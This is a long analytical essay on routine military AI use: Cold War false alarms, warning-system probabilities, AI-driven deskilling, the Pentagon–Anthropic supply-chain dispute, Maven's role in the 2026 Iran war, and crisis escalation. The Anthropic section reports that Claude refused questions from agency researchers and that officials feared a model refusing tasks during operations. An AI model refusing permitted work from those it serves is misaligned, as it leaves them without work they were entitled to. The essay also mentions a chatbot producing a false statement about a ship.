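The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about how close war was. The aircraft on alert are still hard to dismiss as evidence against them, but a force can raise its readiness as a precaution without expecting an attack. There is stronger evidence that RYaN's reporting procedure rewarded one kind of answer and that people gave that answer without believing it. That evidence doesn't depend on what anyone in the Politburo thought.

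If the sceptics are right, routine also helped in 1983. Soviet-bloc officers had watched these exercises for years and knew what a normal one looked like. Supporters of early AI use hope to build similar familiarity.

### Three alarms that people rejected

At about the same time, officers on both sides received much more direct warnings of nuclear attack from their computers and decided not to believe them.

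On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large number of Soviet missiles on the way. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber force. Interceptors took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

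On 3 June 1980 the displays showed two missiles, then 220, and different command centres saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but again the sensors had detected no missiles. NORAD tested its communication lines by sending messages that gave the number of missiles as zero, and a faulty chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault came back three days later.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the destruction of the Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

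It is more useful to ask what evidence and procedures people had in these cases than to treat them as victories of human judgment over machines, as is often done. The Americans had evidence that hadn't passed through the faulty equipment. Satellites and radars fed the displays, but officers could also contact the people who ran those sensors. When the displays showed 220 missiles that no sensor had detected, the cause was plainly a computer problem. The conflicting numbers in 1980 also gave officers reason to doubt the warning. Procedure required a conference to assess a warning before anyone recommended retaliation, so officers routinely had a chance to question it.

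For several minutes Petrov had no second source, because his ground radars couldn't yet have seen the missiles. But he had a clear idea of what an attack should look like, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He was also an engineer who had helped write the system's instructions, and he knew it had gone into service with faults. In later interviews he put the odds that the alarm was real at about even, and said a colleague with ordinary military training might have passed it on. His part is easy to exaggerate, because he could not have launched anything and the officers above him would soon have had their own radar data.

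NORAD's crews were used to alarms. In the 18 months to June 1980, according to a Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, they held 3,703 routine conferences to look at sensor data, nearly seven a day, and another 147 to assess whether something might be a real threat. All this practice in finding innocent explanations probably made the crews good at the job, but it could equally have made them dismiss everything. We can't tell which from these cases, because every alarm was false, and an officer who never believed any warning would also have been right every time.

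The record is also skewed toward alarms that no one acted on. If someone had believed one of these alarms and responded to it, few people might have survived to record what happened.

RYaN had none of the protections that helped at NORAD. Its officers had no equivalent of a radar station to call when they needed to check a sign, such as a report that bankers expected war. Nobody knew how many unusual lights in a ministry would be too few to indicate a real attack. Officers were safer reporting a doubtful sign than rejecting it. The reports built up over years, and there was no single moment when someone had to decide whether the warning was real.

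If an AI assistant combines satellite pictures, radar tracks and intercepted messages into a single assessment, officers may not notice that only one of the three sources indicates an attack. Displaying each source separately and marking the disagreement would let them see the conflict, as the officers at NORAD could.

### What an alarm is worth

How far to believe a warning depends on more than the quality of the warning system. It also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, and Bayes' rule combines the two:

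P(attack | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of an attack on a given day before anyone looks at the system, d is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and f is the chance of an alarm if there isn't.

A good warning system might detect 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the days without one. If the chance of an attack in quiet times is 1 in 100,000 a day, then 100,000 such days will bring, on average, one attack, which the system will almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm is therefore only about 1 percent likely to be real, and officers who have learned to assume a fault will be right about 99 times in 100.

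Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack on any given day to 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10 false alarms. An alarm would then be 91 percent likely to be real. The system is as accurate as before, but anyone who still dismisses its alarms out of habit would probably be ignoring a real attack.

That calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same, but a crisis will probably raise it, since software trained on quiet months may flag the extra ships and aircraft as hostile. If false alarms rise to 5 percent of days, the same 10,000 days produce about 495 false alarms and 99 real ones. An alarm is then only about 17 percent likely to be real.

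| Conditions | Chance of attack that day | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| Crisis, with false alarms as rare as before | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | about 91% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 5% | about 17% |

A 17 percent chance of attack would be high enough to justify waking the minister and moving ships out of harbour, but an officer who opened fire at that probability would be wrong about five times out of six.

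A second warning system can make it much easier to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Suppose it works just as well as the first, with the same 5 percent rate of false alarms, and its errors are independent of the first system's. If it also raises the alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 17 percent to about 80. If it does not, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Officers did roughly this when they checked the sensors in 1979 and 1980. This check fails if both systems run on the same model or rely on the same false report.

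All of these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. NORAD's 147 threat assessments in 18 months come to about one every four days, far more than the assumed 0.1 percent, although most were much less dramatic than a screen full of missiles. Nobody can measure the chance of an attack on a particular night either. Two competent officers could reasonably differ by a factor of ten in their estimates, and that alone would move the answer from "probably false" to "probably real". A year of daily use can give a staff a decent estimate of the false-alarm rate on ordinary days, but not the other figures they need in a crisis.

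In 1973, Israeli military intelligence carried a peacetime habit of discounting Egyptian war preparations into an emergency. That spring, the government took expensive precautions when Egyptian forces seemed to be preparing to attack. Military intelligence considered war unlikely, and no war came. In early October, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, as it had done before. Israel's intelligence chiefs again rated the chance of war as low until almost the last moment, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

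Strait Command's six correct calls about exercises could lead an officer to make the same mistake. But a collision that left sailors in the water would make many innocent movements look hostile, so she could also be wrong to reject the assistant's assessment just because tonight is different. She needs evidence that would differ between an exercise and an attack, such as whether the warships' tugs went with them.

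## Loss of skills, staff and alternatives

An officer who doubts the assistant's assessment of the three warships needs another way to assess them, but after a year of daily use there may no longer be one. Analysts lose practice at work they no longer do. The ministry cuts posts or leaves them unfilled, and data, software and contracts come to fit one supplier's product. This can happen even in a headquarters where trust in the assistant is well calibrated, and knowing how often the assistant is wrong doesn't help if nobody else can do the work.

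### Endoscopists who got used to AI

Medicine provides some of the best measurements of what experienced professionals can still do without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

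Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was also lower than their unaided rate a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance.

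Because the study was observational, something other than AI, such as workload, may explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose 74 percent, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which could have settled whether they did. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season changed too. Budzyń and colleagues reply that the second group of patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

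Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the doctors lost attention more than ability, and attention may come back sooner.

A Norwegian trial gives that idea some support. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

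| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. They suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once people stop using AI.

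This is reassuring for a hospital, but less so for a headquarters in a crisis. The experienced doctors averaged 174 examinations each in the last phase, so a bad first week might not show in their overall rate. They did no better with AI than without it, which suggests they had never relied on it much. Strait Command relies on its assistant every morning and would have to manage without it from the first hour.

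### Taking the AI away without warning

Randomised experiments avoid many of the Polish study's problems, though with much simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, 667 people solved fraction problems, and about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 11 problems the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more. People who had used the AI solved 71 percent of those three, compared with 77 percent for the others. An earlier version showed a gap of 17 points, but it probably screened out fewer weak participants from the AI group.

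How people used the AI may matter more than whether they used it. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores, although the groups had scored about equally on a pretest.

Participants got the same pay whatever they answered, and an officer in a crisis would surely try harder. Fifteen minutes is also too short a time to lose a skill. The AI users more likely missed practice that the others got and became used to instant answers.

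In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did afterwards on their own. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, though weaker players may have been more likely to ask. A commander who judges his analysts by the summaries they produce with the assistant could likewise overestimate how well they would work without it.

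None of these people were staff officers. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the Army can't assume civilian findings will apply in combat and must produce its own evidence at its training centres. The Army said in 2003 that Patriot crews' skills in tracking aircraft had atrophied, but this was a remark in a briefing rather than a test result, and the Army blamed training that concentrated on missiles. On this evidence, any estimate of how much skill officers lose in a year of using AI would be a guess.

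### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills are not worth keeping. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the angle better than even elite pilots can, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues that AI can similarly take over technical detail and leave people more time for strategic choices.

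However, the flight computer travels with the aircraft, while a headquarters assistant depends on a network and a contract. A less encouraging example from aviation is a set of NASA experiments, described by Hay, in which some flight crews had electronic checklists with automated cues about what to do. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them and made the wrong choice more often than crews with paper checklists. They also talked less with one another before deciding, although they had time to talk.

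Pfaff expects machines to sort and match more of the reports while soldiers form ideas about what the enemy intends. That would be a good exchange if people could judge a situation just as well without sorting and matching the reports themselves. At Strait Command, the analysts who used to work on the summary until nine o'clock also learned from doing so which ships normally sail with tugs.

Training with AI can also build skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six endoscopists. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, welcomed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced. But doctors also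 gain experience over three years, so AI may have contributed little to this result. By contrast, *Brainrot* (2026) describes a programming trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novices, in which those with access to AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding bugs than those without it, and did not work significantly faster.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) offers an explanation for these mixed results. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, and argues that AI can either replace practice or add to it. Two programmers can therefore hand in the same AI-assisted work and differ greatly in skill. Yao had to infer AI use from patterns such as fewer failed attempts, so some users may be in the wrong group. If Yao is right, a commander can't tell from a good AI-assisted summary whether its author learned anything, and would have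 to see what the author writes without the assistant.

Newcomers who never learn a skill may be a bigger problem than veterans who lose it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, in which someone loses an ability, from never-skilling, in which a beginner doesn't acquire it because AI does the work that would have taught it. Armed forces move people to new posts every few years, so after one or two rotations, most analysts at Strait Command might never have written a summary without the assistant. They might also have learned from the assistant's wording that warships leaving port are usually on an exercise.

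### Posts that disappear

Practice can restore a skill, but restoring a post that has been cut takes money, a candidate and, for intelligence work, a security clearance. The new analyst then has to learn the strait. A ministry that wants savings has a strong reason to cut such posts, especially when it hears claims that a small cell with the Maven Smart System can do the work of a much larger one. The officials who decide on the cuts may never consider how the remaining staff would manage without the AI assistant, because it worked throughout the period they reviewed.

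Suppose Strait Command's four analysts used to start the summary at five in the morning and finish it at nine, for a total of 16 hours of work. One analyst working alone from five would finish the same summary at nine in the evening, even if she had lost no skill.

The headquarters could recall the three who left if their new commanders released them. The three would remember much of the work after a year, and perhaps rather less after three years. If the ministry had opened a new headquarters with only one analyst from the start, there would be nobody to recall.

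### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A headquarters can also lose its AI because of a dispute it has no part in. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over contract terms, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. Anthropic restricted the use of its model Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in February 2026 it refused Hegseth's request to remove those limits.

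On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from defence contracts. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Claude might not cooperate when forces needed it. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to work during an operation.

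Anthropic disputed that this made it a risk and sued. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. In an October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the government's reading of the law gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive.

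The two courts reached opposite results because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers a supplier whose product could limit an operation, whatever the supplier intends. The dissenting judge thought it also required malicious intent.

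On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation stays in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

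### What the removal of Claude shows

Claude was already part of military operations when the dispute began. Al Jazeera reported that American forces used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Central Command used it through Maven in the war on Iran. The Pentagon set a deadline of 30 September for ending all Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That was almost seven months after the designation, which suggests some work with Claude continued long after Hegseth declared it a risk to operations.

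The long deadline is weak evidence of dependence, because court cases and contract procedures also take time. It also doesn't show how much work staffs had to redo or how well they managed with another model. Replacing a model over seven months is very different from losing it overnight. GenAI.mil grew without Claude, but its users had never had Claude there.

It can be hard even to define what removing a model means. A contractor may have used Claude to build a product or may run Claude inside it, so an officer may depend on Claude without knowing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses. A headquarters would need to list both kinds of use to find out whether it could work without a particular model.

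The Pentagon worried that a supplier might withhold its model, but in this case the customer ordered the model removed. The Pentagon's argument also holds only if units would depend on Claude so heavily that a refusal would lead to deaths. If they could easily do the work another way, a refusal would only be an inconvenience.

### Several suppliers

The Pentagon is responding by adding suppliers, in line with Trump's June memorandum, and already has agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. A staff that already uses models from two companies will still have one if a dispute cuts off the other, an advantage that a force with only one supplier should take seriously.

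Switching to a second supplier's model works best for tasks that any good model can do, such as drafting a memo. But Strait Command has spent a year fitting its order templates, spare-parts tables and incident form to one assistant. Agents built and tested with one model may behave differently with another, so they need retesting. The officers also have no experience of how the new model fails. To keep a second supplier as a working alternative, the headquarters would have to use its model regularly and pay for both.

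The appeals court's ruling may make the supply of models less secure. National Law Review notes that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Suppliers might respond by dropping their restrictions, which would prevent such disputes but leave fewer limits on military use. If they keep them, the Pentagon could end up excluding a second company, perhaps during a crisis in which the restriction suddenly matters.

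Having more suppliers doesn't help when the network fails. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that American forces should expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations, because opponents will jam signals and attack networks and satellites. Daniels also thinks AI could help forces work through such disruption. A copy of the assistant on Strait Command's own computers would keep working if a cable were cut, but Strait Command would still lose it if ordered to remove it.

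### The second day of the standoff

Suppose the minister decides to hold Strait Command's ships back, and the three rival warships stop a few miles from the reef. At noon on the second day, the assistant stops working.

If the network has failed, the headquarters loses the spare-parts tables, the order templates and most of the reports as well as the assistant. The staff still have radios, telephones and whatever they printed. They have less information than before the failure but also less to read, and a duty officer can keep track of six ships with a chart and a radio.

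If the ministry has instead withdrawn the model because it fears the assistant will refuse a task, the reports still arrive. Their number grew during the year because software was reading them. Hay warns that people who face that much information without their usual tools may be unable to decide. If the standoff has tripled the work on the summary, it now takes 48 hours of analysts' time a day. The one remaining analyst can do a quarter of that in a 12-hour shift, while the old team of four could just have done all of it.

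By two o'clock an officer has another supplier's model running. It summarises the reports well and describes the warships' movements as "probably defensive". Over a year, the officers had learned, or thought they had learned, how far to trust the old assistant's phrases. They don't know how far to trust the new model's, and the staff now argue about the model as well as the warships.

Losing the assistant might also help. The analyst can't read everything, so she starts with the reports from the rival port, which she hasn't opened since spring. She sees that the tugs never left. Or she could spend the afternoon on those reports and miss a message that the rival's ships are short of fuel and about to go home. The headquarters has little basis for judging which is more likely, because it has not worked without the assistant since January.

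### Exercises without AI

Armies already practise with map and compass in case satellite navigation fails, and Hay wants units to practise for the loss or corruption of AI in the same way. Such exercises could keep old skills in use and teach newcomers work they have never done. Units would also learn which records exist only inside the AI assistant, whom to call for the source reports, and how many people the work actually takes.

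After the AI software arrived, doctors in the Polish study still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations (47 percent) without it, far more practice than any headquarters is likely to schedule. If AI really caused their detection rate to fall, regular work without it was not enough to prevent the fall. One possible reason is that a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out that day. Exercises without AI should therefore use old cases with known answers, so that analysts can learn afterwards what they missed.

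If a staff knows a week ahead that it will do an exercise without the AI assistant, it can print the tables and borrow analysts, so it learns little about a sudden loss. Organisers could instead switch the assistant off halfway through, or leave it on and feed it false reports. With false reports, the staff may not realise that it needs to use something else, as it would if the assistant failed visibly.

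Hay doesn't estimate the staff time required, but a rough calculation for Strait Command is possible. If four analysts wrote the summary by hand one morning every two weeks, they would spend 416 hours a year on it. That is about a quarter of one full-time post, or a twelfth of the staff time of the three lost posts, though the analysts' new commanders would have to release them on those mornings. Two days without AI every quarter for all two hundred staff would take 1,600 working days a year, equal to about seven posts. Staff would also get no practice at using the assistant well on those days, and supporters of early use consider that practice just as important.

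Hegseth's January memorandum orders a funding review for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which gives American commanders another obstacle to training without it. Unofficially, they may also avoid such exercises because the results could show that one analyst can't do the work of four without AI, and someone would then have to ask the ministry to restore the other three posts.

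## Faster planning, decision time and what rivals expect

Some American staffs went to war in 2026 with an AI system they already used every day. The Maven Smart System puts satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map and helps staff choose targets and assign weapons to them. Soldiers developed it in exercises, headquarters adopted it for daily use, and Central Command then used it against Iran. This is the closest well-documented case to routine use followed by fighting. But President Trump had already decided to attack, so we can learn more from it about how fast a staff plans than about how a government decides whether to fight.

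### From exercises to Central Command

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers practised finding targets, getting approval to strike them and firing, first in simulations and then with live rounds. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. Supporters of early use hope for discoveries like the one soldiers made when they noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. The developers then improved the algorithm.

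The best-known claim about Maven also comes from the exercises. According to Probasco, the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed people involved in the project but gives no test data and doesn't define performance. Some of the 2,000 may have done work that staff or contractors outside the cell of 20 still do. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, against people who were trying to hide.

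The comparison is probably about speed more than accuracy. According to figures Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers in the corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, though the software has changed since then. Army leaders hoped units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

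General Michael Kurilla championed Maven as commander of the corps and, according to C4ISRNET, took elements of the system with him when he moved to Central Command. Staff had good reasons to want Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes Cameron Stanley saying that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said that staff had spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that collects the data could give analysts many times as much time for analysis.

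### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

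CSIS says the first day's total of 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven, but doesn't show how it calculated this. On the opening day of the main air campaign against Iraq in 2003, coalition forces flew about 1,700 sorties, including about 500 cruise missile launches. The implied earlier limit of 100 targets a day therefore looks too low, unless CSIS means what a staff of a given size could handle. Planners also prepared first-day targets before the war, so the staff did not choose 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

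In the campaign's best-documented error, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on that first day, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials who worked on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation explain that the American targeting database still listed the school as military. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

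The evidence about AI's part in the campaign varies a great deal in quality.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| American forces used Maven to help strike targets in Iran | Stanley's testimony to Congress |
| Maven, with Anthropic's Claude inside it, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets | Press reports relayed by The Decoder |
| Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes | Unnamed officials who worked on the investigation |
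| Some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | The same officials |
| The school would have survived if staff had not used AI | Nobody has shown this |

The fourth claim is the most relevant to the effects of daily use. If it is true, the staff showed automation bias. The officials could not explain why anyone expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and nothing suggests its software was at fault. But two people familiar with its contracts said users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says. Months of daily use could easily create such an understanding, though neither these two people nor the officials say when any such understanding formed.

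CNN's reporting fits this explanation poorly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who say that the target-development platform did warn users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". If so, haste did more harm than misplaced trust in software. Both accounts could be true if they concern different programs or different people. The investigation's report might settle the matter, but in October Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

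The Minab error also differs from the one that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the same war. A chatbot produced the false statement about the ship, but the false label at Minab was already in the database and could also have misled staff working by hand. A slower process would still have given more people a chance to look at a recent photograph, and better software might have helped too. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with it says it has already caught some anomalies.

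### A budget for decision time

Whether faster staff work gives leaders more time depends on what the other side does. Suppose a government has 30 minutes between the first warning of an attack and the last moment at which an order would still help. If its staff need 20 of those minutes to check the reports and prepare options, its leaders have 10 left:

time to decide = warning time − staff time

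If a state has 30 minutes of warning and staff work takes 20, its leaders have 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the staff work to 5 minutes, they have 25. But if the rival also becomes faster and the warning shrinks to 10 minutes, they have only 5, half of what they had before either side adopted AI.

| | Warning stays at 30 minutes | Faster rival cuts warning to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff need 20 minutes | 10 minutes to decide | Options arrive 10 minutes too late |
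| Staff need 5 minutes | 25 minutes to decide | 5 minutes to decide |

AI gives the leaders 15 more minutes whatever the rival does. A government that stays slow while its rival speeds up has no time to decide, which is a strong argument for adopting AI. But if the rival faces the same choice, both will adopt it and have 5 minutes each, when they could have had 10 by staying slow together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

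The dilemma disappears if warning shrinks by less than the staff time saved. That is quite possible, because AI mainly shortens the rival's planning, not a missile's flight or a warship's trip to the reef. Faster planning reduces warning only where the other side would have noticed the preparations. AI could also lengthen the warning by finding signs of an attack earlier. If it found them 15 minutes sooner, a government with a fast rival and a fast staff would have 20 minutes to decide.

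Governments also create some deadlines that their rivals have not imposed. Even if the three warships near Strait Command need four hours to reach the reef, the minister expects an answer within fifty minutes because the staff have delivered one within the hour all year.

### Where the saved time goes

Before the attack on Iran, Maven saved hours of work on the target lists. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, and the saved time seems to have gone into striking more targets. Politicians made that choice and might have made it without Maven, but the software made it easier to carry out.

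There were also few people left to use the time for reviewing targets. According to the Los Angeles Times, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, so even 40 people couldn't finish in a 12-hour shift. The officials don't know whether such a review would have saved the school.

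Shereshevsky worries more broadly that software that finds and processes more targets can let an army cause far more destruction without breaking the law of war. The law permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't require it, and in the past they left many alone partly because they couldn't find or process them all. He presents this argument as theory and leaves open whether armies that hate their enemy would show more restraint without the software.

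Saved time is more likely to go to deliberation if someone is assigned to use it that way. Kurilla judged Maven's developers by how efficient targeting became. That is a reasonable measure for an artillery exercise, but if commanders judge a staff by the number of targets it finds, the staff will use a spare hour to find more. If every approval required a recent photograph, the staff would spend some of that hour looking for one. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become normal across office and combat systems, forces may give up human consideration for speed.

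Fear that the rival will shoot first can also undo the benefit of faster staff work, for leaders on either side. A minister who thinks the other side will wait can spend 25 minutes on the telephone to its capital, but one who expects it to shoot first will probably give an order in the fifth minute and use the other 20 to prepare the next one.

### What a rival sees

Rival officers have to judge Strait Command's assistant by how quickly the command's ships react in exercises and by what officials and suppliers say in public, because they can't inspect it. American officials have said a lot, including Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if the country were at war. According to Al-Monitor, a speaker at a Palantir event claimed that a system that shortens the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. A Chinese planner could reasonably take that sales pitch as a threat.

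Because Strait Command's staff now plans faster, the rival may conclude that the command can also attack faster. That fear might lead the rival to keep more ships at sea and let local commanders fire without asking permission, which would give everyone less warning. The faster planning might also deter the rival from trying to seize the reef quickly, because it would no longer expect to surprise anyone.

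The rival may also think software has authority to act. When a patrol boat turns towards the rival's ships, the officers aboard them can't tell whether a captain or an AI agent ordered the turn. They may keep their distance, or they may sink the boat before it can fire. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the statement doesn't cover conventional forces such as patrol boats, and neither side can check the other's software.

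If a rival regards military AI as prone to accidents, it may treat a strange manoeuvre as a fault and telephone before responding. That would help if the manoeuvre was a fault. But the rival could also dismiss a deliberate warning as a fault, or blame its software for a deliberate act of its own. There is little public evidence on which of these interpretations Chinese or Russian commanders favour, because researchers have mostly tested how Americans react.

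### Wargames and surveys with human players

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND tested some of these ideas in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In their wargame, players took the parts of the United States, China and other Asian states in a future confrontation, with forces that included many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much freedom to give those systems, and some gave them more to show that they were serious. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation, because machines used force in situations the players had not foreseen.

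The players' use of autonomy as a signal matters because it means a state might delegate authority in a crisis so that its rival notices. But this was a single exploratory game. Most of the weapons did not exist, so the organisers had to assume how they would behave, and the escalation partly depended on those assumptions. The RAND team also thought crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, since a state that puts its own people at risk appears more committed.

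In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, found that groups escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a plane with a crew. The groups had national-security experience, and all played the same crisis, in which an adversary shot down one of their aircraft. Those that lost a drone faced less pressure to retaliate because no one had died.

A real crisis in June 2019 followed a similar pattern to the wargames. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, Trump prepared to strike Iran but called it off. He said that having someone aboard would have made a big difference. We can't know from this one case what he would have done if a pilot had died.

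Drones may still increase the number of incidents, because governments are more willing to send them into dangerous places. Suppose a state loses one crewed aircraft a year, with a 40 percent chance of retaliation. If it instead loses five drones a year, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one retaliation is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. The yearly risk is about the same, even though each loss is much less likely to provoke retaliation. These numbers are invented. Lin-Greenberg's players also responded to the loss of remotely piloted aircraft, not machines that chose their own actions.

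Michael Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg studied AI directly in *Algorithms and Influence* (2022), using conjoint survey experiments, which randomly vary several features of a scenario to estimate how much each one matters. American foreign-policy experts and members of the public read about crises in which a rival used autonomous or human-operated weapons, then gave their views on how to respond. AI had some effect on their views, but the type of attack and the countries' alliances mattered more.

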